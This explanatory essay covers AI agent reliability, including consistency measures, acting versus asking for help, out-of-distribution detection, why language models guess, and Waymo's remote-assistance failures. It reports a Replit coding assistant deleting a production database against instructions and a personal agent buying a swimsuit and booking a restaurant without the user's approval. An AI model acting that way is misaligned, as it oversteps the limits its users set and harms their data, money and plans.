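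One measure that avoids this problem is the probability that an agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. An agent whose confidence is unrelated to its success scores 0.5. The most accurate agent in the table scored 0.54, so its confidence was almost useless for telling its successes from its failures.

The finding that reliability lags behind capability thus depends partly on how the researchers built the score. Robustness had little room to rise, and an agent that fails every time can score well on consistency. But agents that can do the tasks still do them inconsistently, and agents' confidence barely distinguishes success from failure. These are real weaknesses, and neither comes from the averaging.

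The changes to tools and wording were also mild and left the right answer the same. Models coped well with changes such as a new date format. In the altered terminals, where the usual solution stopped working, even GPT-5.5 lost up to a quarter of its success. High robustness scores on the mild changes are therefore weak evidence of how an agent would handle a change that makes its usual action wrong.

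### Would enough capability make separate measures redundant?

An obvious objection is that an agent which always succeeded would be reliable by definition, so developers could simply make models more capable and wait. Rabanser and colleagues list this among the objections to their approach, and arithmetic partly supports it. If p is the average success rate over k attempts at each task, then

pass^k ≥ 1 − k(1 − p)

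because each failed attempt can spoil at most one task. With three attempts and an average of 98 per cent, between 94 and 98 per cent of tasks must succeed every time. With Astra's average of 62.5 per cent on the everyday tasks, the figure could have been anything from 0 to 62.5. The average therefore says almost everything about consistent success when it is very high, and very little in the middle of the range, where many agents still are.

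*APIFlow-Bench* fits the objection well. Nineteen models attempted 467 tasks five times each. The leading models' rates of succeeding all five times were only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points below their average success rates, while the gap for the small model GPT-5.4-mini was 26.3 points. All 19 models scored within 7 points of one another when one success in five tries was enough, but their scores spread over 44 points when all five tries had to succeed. On these tasks the stronger models were also the more reliable ones, and making them reliable did not require a separate programme of research.

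Rabanser's group says that high capability does not by itself make a system reliable, and that a less capable system can be very reliable within its limits. Several results support this. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compared 164 pairs of models whose accuracy differed by no more than 3 points. In 87 per cent of the pairs, the models differed more in the share of questions they answered reliably than in accuracy. Two small Llama models had almost the same average score on a test of general knowledge, but differed by 10 points in how often they were right five times out of five. The less consistent model was more often right at least once. Llama models of that size are now old, but the comparison shows that models with nearly equal averages can behave quite differently.

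A change that helps a model solve more tasks doesn't always help it solve them consistently. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 17 tasks that involve programming engineering simulations. When the models worked as agents in a simple harness instead of writing the program in a single pass, all six solved a larger share of the tasks at least once in three attempts, but only four solved a larger share in all three. With this harness, Claude Opus 5 solved 96.5 per cent of the tasks at least once but only 77.1 per cent all three times.

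Differences in task difficulty explain much of the disagreement. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gave models compound tasks and matching baseline versions, with four attempts at each. GPT-5.6 Sol was fairly reliable on the baseline tasks but unreliable on the compound ones. The gap between what it solved at least once and what it solved every time was 9 points on the baseline tasks and 27 on the compound tasks.

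On a fixed set of tasks, reliability tends to follow capability, so an owner who gives each new model the same job can expect fewer failures. But people rarely keep the job the same. When a robot stops making mistakes on one floor, its owner sends it to the next building, and when an agent can finish an hour's work, somebody gives it a day's. If the work grows as fast as the model's ability, the failure rate may never fall. This could explain why users still complain about unreliable agents even though models have improved greatly over two years, and it is a reason to keep measuring reliability.

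Average success also doesn't measure how bad the failures are. Rabanser and colleagues mention a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. A hundred good runs don't compensate for a failure like that, but a benchmark would count it as one failed attempt, the same as a badly formatted answer.

A high score on exact questions also does not show that a model will do what somebody wanted. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Humanity's First Exam, yet in the same month Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user is asking for. He added that most feedback on the model has been negative. This is a commentator's impression, not a measurement, but the exam could not have detected the problem because every question in it has a definite answer.

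The arithmetic behind the objection also works only if the average is measured under the conditions of use. A robot's record on dry floors doesn't provide an average for freshly painted stairs.

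## Can stopping or asking for help cover the remaining failures?

An owner can put up with an agent that sometimes can't do the job if it stops or asks for help before it does any damage. Safety engineers rely on this fallback whenever a machine leaves the conditions it was designed for. For this to work, the agent has to recognise that it is in trouble, and somebody has to be free to help.

### When to act and when to ask

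Suppose a mistake costs 100 and asking a person costs 2, counting the interruption and the delay. If the agent is right with probability p, acting costs 100(1 − p) on average, so acting is cheaper when

100(1 − p) < 2

or p > 0.98. The agent should act only if it is more than 98 per cent confident. In general, the threshold is 1 minus the cost of asking divided by the cost of a mistake. If the worst outcome is a late box of stationery, with a cost of 4, the delivery robot can act on anything better than even odds.

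The rule assumes that the person always gives the right answer. If people are wrong 1 time in 100, the expected loss from asking rises to 2 + 1 = 3, and the threshold falls to 97 per cent.

The rule fails when the agent is overconfident. Suppose an agent reports 99 per cent confidence on each of 100 tasks but gets only 90 right. It never asks for help, and its ten mistakes cost 1,000, whereas asking every time would have cost 200. If the agent always overstates its confidence in the same way, the owner can correct for this by treating a reported 99 per cent as 90 per cent.

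But that correction puts every task below the threshold, so the agent now asks about all of them. To do better, it must be less confident on the tasks it will fail than on the others. An agent that identified those ten tasks would ask ten times, at a total cost of 20. Current agents are far from this. In the comparison by Rabanser and colleagues, the most accurate agent's confidence separated its successes from its failures little better than chance.

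### Recognising an unfamiliar input

Engineers have several ways to detect that an input is unlike the training data. The simplest is to stop the robot when the classifier gives its best label a probability below some threshold, say 0.9. But a classifier may correctly label a photograph of freshly painted stairs as "stairs" with a probability of 0.99. The robot would not stop, even though the classifier was trained only to label the image, not to judge whether the robot should climb.

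Another method measures how far the input is from the nearest training examples and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a limit. The measure of distance has to suit the task, as with Boult and colleagues' definition of novelty.

Engineers can also train several models and compare their answers. Disagreement can be a useful warning, since D'Amour and colleagues found that models that do equally well on familiar inputs may differ on unfamiliar ones. But the comparison gives no warning if all the models have learned the same shortcut.

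*Looking Forward* (Xing and Lin, 2025) recommends placing such checks between the parts of an agent. A planner would then accept a model's output only if the uncertainty is low enough, and otherwise call a person or start a fallback.

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues studied how well any detector could work if it learns only from familiar examples, as it must when nobody has foreseen the unfamiliar ones. They call detection learnable if some training method gets ever closer to the performance of the best available classifier as the number of examples grows. The same method must do this for every kind of unfamiliar input under consideration, however common that kind turns out to be.

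They prove that this is impossible if familiar and unfamiliar inputs can look alike. Suppose 30 per cent of a robot's training pictures show glossy steps that are dry, and wet paint always looks glossy too. The robot could accept glossy steps as familiar or flag them as unfamiliar. Its error rate depends on how many of the pictures it meets in use show wet paint:

| Share of pictures showing wet paint | Errors if it accepts glossy steps (%) | Errors if it flags glossy steps (%) |
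|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 27 |
| 1 in 2 | 50 | 15 |

Accepting is better in the first case and flagging in the second. But the training pictures, all of dry steps, are the same in both cases, so no method that learns from them alone can always make the better choice.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs can be unlearnable even when they never look like familiar ones. Fang and colleagues prove this for classifiers of limited flexibility that can accept infinitely many inputs as familiar. For a standard type of neural network, they show that when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, detection is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera can produce only finitely many pictures, but there are so many that this result is little reassurance.

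Detection is still learnable for images when the unfamiliar ones clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style. A longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), extends the analysis to detectors that only rank inputs by how familiar they seem, and repeats the advice not to expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, find the earlier theory too pessimistic, since detectors work reasonably well in practice. They use a weaker standard, under which the number of examples needed may vary from case to case, and show that detection is then learnable in several cases where the earlier theory said it was not. Both papers' theorems allow for a good detector in a particular building but rule out a general guarantee, so engineers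 still have to measure how many unfamiliar situations a robot misses.

### Why models guess

Language models can also fail to ask for help because they guess when unsure, according to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

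Kalai and colleagues begin their explanation with the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no learnable pattern. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the text contains no errors.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage this. They give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess can never score less than "I don't know". Suppose two models can each reliably answer 70 of 100 questions. On the other 30, one answers "I don't know" and scores 70 overall, while the other guesses, gets 6 right and scores 76. Developers who train and select models for high scores will prefer the second. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular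 benchmarks and found that nine, including SWE-bench, a test of software repair, gave no credit for "I don't know".

Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the instructions, and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer while "I don't know" scores 0. The expected score of an answer that is right with probability p is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.5, a wrong answer costs 1 point. The guessing model falls to 76 − 24 = 52, and the honest one stays at 70.

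This is equivalent to the rule for acting or asking. Suppose a mistake causes a loss of 100 and asking causes a loss of 2. Compared with asking, acting correctly avoids a loss of 2, and acting wrongly adds a loss of 98. The added loss is 49 times the avoided one, which matches the penalty for t = 0.98. A developer could therefore set the penalty from the losses involved in the job. Kalai and colleagues, however, consider it impractical to match real harms in a general benchmark and would settle for explicit but somewhat arbitrary targets.

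The argument about incentives is convincing, but it rests on theory and a survey of benchmarks, not on a comparison of models trained under the two kinds of scoring. Kalai and colleagues also note that their framework leaves out errors that depend on what the user meant, as when somebody asks about phones and means landlines. Many of the questions an agent should ask would prevent errors of this kind.

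Evidence from 2026 suggests that models still go ahead too often. Even the best model tested on SaliTrap often helped with impossible plans, although simply telling models to check feasibility first made some of them more careful.

People who use personal agents have had similar trouble. Mint describes a woman whose agent sends her a link to approve before it pays by credit card. She asked it only to suggest alternatives to a swimsuit she had returned, but it bought one without her approval. The shop had refunded her in store credit, and spending that didn't trigger the link. The designers had made asking depend on the method of payment, which left a gap like the one engineers leave when they list operating conditions and forget about paint. The agent also booked a restaurant for an evening when she had other plans, although it had been told about them. She reckons it works perfectly 90 per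 cent of the time.

### People who finish the agent's calls

Some companies employ people to take over when an agent gets stuck. Shivam's *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous* describes a test at Meta that Reuters uncovered in September 2026. Meta's personal agent, Muse, calls American businesses to book appointments, check stock and get quotes. In the test, which covered half of Meta's employees, Muse could pass a request to a trained contractor, who made the call instead.

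A Meta vice-president reported that the human callers succeeded 95 to 98 per cent of the time, and that the AI succeeded less often when it called alone. Some of the AI's failures had nothing to do with its ability. For example, one insurance company kept hanging up when it recognised an automated caller.

The success rate of the whole service also depends on how often Muse detects that it needs help. Suppose Muse completes 70 of every 100 calls, and people complete 96 per cent of the calls it hands over. If Muse hands over all 30 of its failures, the service completes about 99 calls. If it hands over only half of them because it misclassifies the rest as successes, the service completes about 84.

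Handing over to a person can create new problems. The contractor may need the customer's name, account details or medical history. One employee warned that Meta was "one bug away from unnecessary information being leaked to human callers", and another reported that a contractor had made a racist remark during a call. Meta said that employees' feedback had been overwhelmingly positive and that it was running the test to develop privacy and safety protections before any public release.

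Google had also used people to back up Duplex, an earlier system for booking tables and appointments by phone. In 2019 about a quarter of its calls began with a human caller, and people had to step in on 15 per cent of the others. Duplex therefore completed about 64 per cent of calls by itself (0.75 × 0.85), even though Google had restricted it to a few narrow tasks.

### The record of driverless taxis

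This kind of fallback has had its longest public trial in driverless cars. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that a car that can't determine how to proceed contacts a remote operations team. A team member advises the car on the safest action without steering it, and the car then normally continues.

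By the end of June 2026, the taxis had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo publishes their crash rates next to an estimate for human drivers:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 |

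Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that operators must file with the federal road-safety regulator, regardless of fault. The human crash rates come from police records and mileage estimates for the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, because crash rates vary widely by location. For example, the human injury rate is 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles.

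It also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74 per cent, so the conclusion doesn't depend on it.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, independently compared Waymo's cars with human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. It counted only the Waymo crashes it judged an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, injury crashes were 81 per cent less frequent, almost the same as in Waymo's own figures.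 The difference for all crashes varied by city, from 76 per cent fewer in Phoenix to 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

This is strong evidence that the taxis injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the same kinds of streets. It isn't evidence about freeways, which the comparison leaves out, or about snow, which these cities rarely get. The comparison also counts only crashes, so it misses other failures, such as a taxi blocking a fire engine.

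### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's engineers had foreseen dark traffic lights. The cars treat such a junction as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day.

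The Voice of San Francisco reports that the cars managed well at first. As they met more dark junctions towards evening, they sent more requests than the remote staff could answer, and cars waited at junctions for a reply. Waymo later told the city that about 70 people were on duty at any time for its entire fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. The fleet had more than 2,500 cars, an average of at least 35 per person. The mobile network also failed, and cars lost contact with the staff.

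At 5:46 pm, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive about a car that was keeping a fire engine from reaching a fire. Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026) reports that Waymo suspended the service at 6 pm, but more than two hours passed before the chief executive told Lurie that every reported location was clear.

City officials later cited Waymo data showing almost 1,600 stops of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The county's transport authority, SFCTA, says that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of crews going to two fires, one of which had caused the power cut. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco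 over past failures* reports that they waited on hold for 53 minutes in at least one case.

Stopping to ask for help is a sensible precaution for a single car, but a fleet can need more help at once than its staff can give. Suppose each of 1,000 cars needs help 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. On average 10 need help at once, and more than 20 do so only about 0.2 per cent of the time, so a staff of 20 would almost always be enough. But if a power cut makes a third of the cars ask together, and each answer takes a minute, the last car waits about 17 minutes. The cars don't need help independently, because they run the same software and meet the same problem at the same time. The assumption of independence was also wrong for the separately written programs, which turned out to fail together.

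Stanford CIS, a law-school research centre, points out that some of the waiting robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is hard if the system and its remote staff handle each car separately.

The rule for asking suggests that the cars should have asked less often as the queue for answers grew. The penalty for asking is small when somebody answers at once, but it rises with the wait. If a long wait at a junction raises it from 2 to 20, the threshold for going without asking drops from 98 to 80 per cent, and a car that is 90 per cent sure should go. In line with this, Waymo's main repair is to tell the cars about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. It has also revised its emergency procedures. Waymo says it set up the confirmation requests out of caution when it operated on a smaller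 scale.

Outside experts blamed different things. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal regulator, wants the government to require backup remote staff for catastrophes, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Billy Riggs, an engineering professor, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, but that regulators had required them to have one.

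More staff would shorten the queue, but they can't help a car with no signal. A fallback for such an emergency has to work without help, for instance by getting the car out of the junction before it stops.

Even after the repairs, Waymo cars contributed to gridlock again during the celebrations on 4 July 2026. The mayor then asked for state standards covering major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

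### School buses, floods and roadworks

During the power cut, the cars detected an unusual situation but requested help too often. In other incidents, cars kept driving when they should have stopped. Adding remote staff doesn't help when a car fails to request assistance.

CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because some had passed school buses that had their red lights flashing and stop arms out. The article also reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May 2026 because cars were driving into flooded streets. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo also recalled more than 3,000 vehicles over the software fault behind such incidents. For driverless cars, a recall usually means a software update.

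Failures at roadworks proved harder to fix. After its cars drove into closed construction zones in April and May 2026, Waymo stopped using freeways and recalled almost 3,900 vehicles. It returned to freeways in July, as Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway police who were deliberately slowing traffic, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Nobody was hurt in the construction zone, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars an "imminent hazard" and banned them from the state's freeways. Waymo then suspended freeway driving everywhere else.

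All of this happened while the company's crash rate per mile was falling, which is possible because rare situations have little effect on the average. If they made up 1 mile in 10,000, and the cars caused injuries there at 100 times their usual rate, the overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.68 per million miles. A passenger can reasonably rely on that average, but it doesn't reflect the risk to a road crew or a child getting off a school bus.

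Human drivers also pass school buses and drive into floods, and the power cut jammed the streets for everyone. But people's mistakes vary more. One driver may misread a row of cones that the next reads correctly, whereas three Waymo cars entered the same closed zone. A single update can repair a shared fault in every car, but the freeway incidents show that an update may fix the cases engineers have studied and miss later ones.

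Waymo now sometimes withdraws its whole fleet before the cars get into difficulty. On 18 November 2026, as a storm flooded streets around San Francisco, it suspended service throughout the Bay Area, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026). This prevents a queue of cars waiting for help and keeps any car from misjudging a puddle, but it leaves passengers without robotaxis that day. It works for storms because forecasters can predict them. Koopman wants regulators to demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake, which would arrive without warning and could disable the roads, the power and the mobile network together.
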